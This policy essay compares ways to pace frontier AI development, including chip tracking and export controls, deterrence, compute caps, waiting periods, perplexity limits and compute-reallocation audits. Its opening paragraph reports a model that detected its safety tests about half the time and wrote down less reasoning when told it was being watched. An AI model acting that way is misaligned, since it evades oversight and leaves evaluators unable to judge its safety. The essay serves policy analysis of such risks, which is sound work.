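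The weakest step is the testing. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that when outside researchers tested OpenAI's model Astra, it detected the test about half the time. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A compute threshold can select a model for testing, but it doesn't make the tests reliable. Rodriguez adds that such tests usually happen when a model is already close to dangerous, and by then someone could steal it.

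### A lead spent on safety

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let developers greatly reduce the risk. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they paused for a year or two and China did not, they would probably lose their lead.

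Export controls therefore have to lengthen the lead as well as protect it. In ChinaTalk's model, the November rule on rented chips could set China's compute back by about six months if it blocked 60 per cent of rentals. That would bring the total setback to 12 to 18 months, but only by the end of 2028, and the delay in capability would probably be shorter. Amodei also wants limits on chipmaking equipment and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Theft or distillation could let a rival copy the leader's models and need less compute of its own.

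This plan is most likely to fail when America has to use its lead to slow down. All the leading American developers would have to do so together, and President Trump has refused to support a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will enforce the chip controls but skip the safety work they were meant to allow time for. Zvi criticises Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* because he thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests, which makes fear of China a weak reason not to slow down.

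### Denial and deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that great powers will not restrain themselves voluntarily. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's attempt to build superintelligence threatens all the others, because that state might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, bombing the data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to attempt superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let other states see what happens inside them.

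Compute matters to this plan in two ways. Chip tracking keeps large stocks of chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and would have to continue for as long as such groups could misuse AI. Deterrence between great powers also depends on dangerous projects needing large data centres, because a rival must be able to find and damage them. If a few hundred chips in an ordinary building became enough, a rival would have no obvious target.

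Deterrence is the weaker half. A state would have to notice a rival's project in time, judge correctly that it was dangerous, and be willing to risk war over it. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a chatbot or a system meant for military dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that surveillance of rival projects and agreement on escalation thresholds are "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. An uncertain threat might still make a government hesitate to spend many billions of dollars on a site that a rival could destroy, but an attack on the site would not remove copied weights or researchers' knowledge of the method.

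### An international cap on training

Scher and colleagues propose strict limits of 10^24 operations for a training run and 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took more than three times the permitted compute.

States would verify the cap with the chip tracking, tamper-resistant monitoring devices and mutual inspections that Barnett describes. Some small or narrowly focused training runs would remain legal, but runs above 10^22 operations would require approval. The devices would therefore have to distinguish training from inference and confirm that each training job was permitted.

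The 16-chip limit leaves a gap that developers could use by linking many small clusters. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which is about 10^15 useful operations per second for each chip, a cluster of 16 H100s performs this many operations in 90 days:

16 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP

Eight such clusters could together reach the 10^24 limit in that time, and 80 could reach 10^25. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 each, 80 clusters would cost about $40 million. Linking them over the internet would waste some of their capacity, but methods for doing so already work for small models. Barnett discusses several responses. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the model each site could train, or they could lower the 16-chip limit. They could also use intelligence agencies to search for hidden projects, or ask internet providers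 to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a skilled developer might disguise these. Each of these measures would bring more people and businesses under surveillance.

The cap would have to last until somebody could build superintelligence safely, and nobody knows when that will be. The hardest step, getting both the United States and China to agree, comes first. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик* describes four levels of international agreement he considered in September, in order of difficulty: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, shared tests before release, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a general slowdown or pause. He thinks the last is unlikely in the near future because states could not verify it well enough to rule out cheating.

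Zvi points out that this is partly an argument against pausing unilaterally. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other reasons for not pausing, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would still apply in that case. Zvi finds no good explanation of why Amodei believes the second.

### Tracking now, restraint later

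Governments could follow Barnett's own recommendations without agreeing that AI is too dangerous to build. They would find and track chips now, while most of the computing power is in large data centres, so that a later government could impose a cap if it wanted one. He argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. If he is right, the tracking would be useful even to a government that chose a milder policy.

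Governments have to keep tracking chips until they decide whether to impose a cap on compute, and meanwhile better algorithms and wider sales of chips make a cap harder to enforce. The decision is the weakest step. A government with a perfect chip register could still wait too long, because there is no agreed sign that it should act. People who think a cap could never be justified will see only drawbacks in this plan, including the risk that a future government uses the register for something else.

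### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to a letter that AI company employees had published in July. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how capable systems go wrong. Current models show such failures, so he thinks developers could now use extra time well.

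Amodei's September essay sets out a plan with three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on unchecked progress, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In this plan, compute control matters only for dealing with China, through the export controls he wants to keep.

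The November essay proposes a law with five elements, none of which is a limit on compute: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. During the wait its researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs the company:

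delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If a new model doubles the speed of research, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets research back by 30 to 45 days. The setback is 5 to 8 days if the model speeds up research by only 10 per cent, and 54 to 81 days if it speeds up research tenfold. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI is accelerating research most, which is when Amodei thinks a delay matters. But the setback could never exceed 90 days for each new model.

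Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It has also postponed pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the postponement or the wait. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and it decides which work is exempt as safety research. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October. The objection is fair for promises a company makes to itself, but embedded evaluators could answer much of it if they could see which jobs the new model was doing.

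OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want society to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

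perplexity = e^*L*

Here *L* is the average loss per token, the same quantity that appears in scaling laws. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Under the scaling law given earlier, with α = 0.05, lowering perplexity from 10 to 8 takes about 7.7 times as much compute. As long as training methods stay the same, a perplexity limit therefore works much like a compute limit. When methods improve, a developer can get below 8 with less compute, so a model can break the perplexity limit while staying within the compute limit.

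Perplexity also has weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The article does not say who would enforce the limits, and it proposes no control over compute.

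### A pacing plan based on compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, centres on compute. Each company would log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. The companies would then limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share starts at 64 per cent, while serving customers takes 19 per cent and research that does not raise capabilities takes 4 per cent.

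They suggest a cap of 15 per cent. A company with a million H100-equivalents could still use 150,000 of them to improve its models, enough for about 19 training runs of 10^26 operations a year. The amount would also grow with the company. If its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world total, the permitted 15 per cent would equal the original 64 per cent after:

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 1.5 years

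Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves itself very rapidly, by one year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI researchers' international agreement. They admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. A company would gain from labelling an experiment as safety work, and much research serves both safety and capabilities.

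### Which instruments work without compute control?

Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every pacing proposal would benefit from audited compute figures, even those that limit something other than compute. Without such figures, a company could follow a rule on some of its chips and hide or misreport what it does with the rest. This is a good argument for keeping records of compute, a much smaller step than restricting who may have chips.

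| Instrument | Does it work without compute control? | What compute control adds |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Yes, but mostly after the harm | Records that help investigators |
| Regulation of large developers as entities | Yes, if revenue or research spending decides who is covered | A way to notice developers that are small or hidden |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Mostly, at companies that cooperate | A check that the company has shown all its work |
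| Waiting periods for new models | Partly; evaluators have to see how the company uses the model | Logs of the jobs each model does |
| Perplexity limits | Yes, if developers agree on how to measure it | A way to notice undeclared models |
| Caps on training or research compute | No | The limit itself |
| Keeping frontier AI from a rival state | Only in part, by protecting weights and restricting access | Denial of the chips needed to train or run models at scale |

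Liability needs no information about chips, since a court can decide whether a developer took reasonable care and order it to pay for the damage. Amodei and Zvi both want to keep liability but think it is not enough alone. One reason is that the damage might be more than a developer could pay for. Amodei has warned that a botnet run by AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market launch on record.

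Entity-based regulation applies to a company rather than to each model. California does this only in part, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold. A law that used revenue alone would cover companies such as OpenAI without anyone counting operations, but it would miss a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet. A test based on research spending would cover the start-up, but a secret project would escape both tests.

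Audits can examine more of what a company does, but they depend on its cooperation. Zvi reports that the developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. As an example, he cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as its real policy. A log of chip-hours would not solve this problem, because it would show an auditor how much compute a company used but not whether its model is safe.

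An American court or auditor also has no authority over a laboratory in China. Beijing could order audits of its own, but Washington would need a way to confirm the results. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires such verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. Amodei doubts that a general slowdown could be verified soon, so he relies on export controls to keep China behind while American companies slow down.
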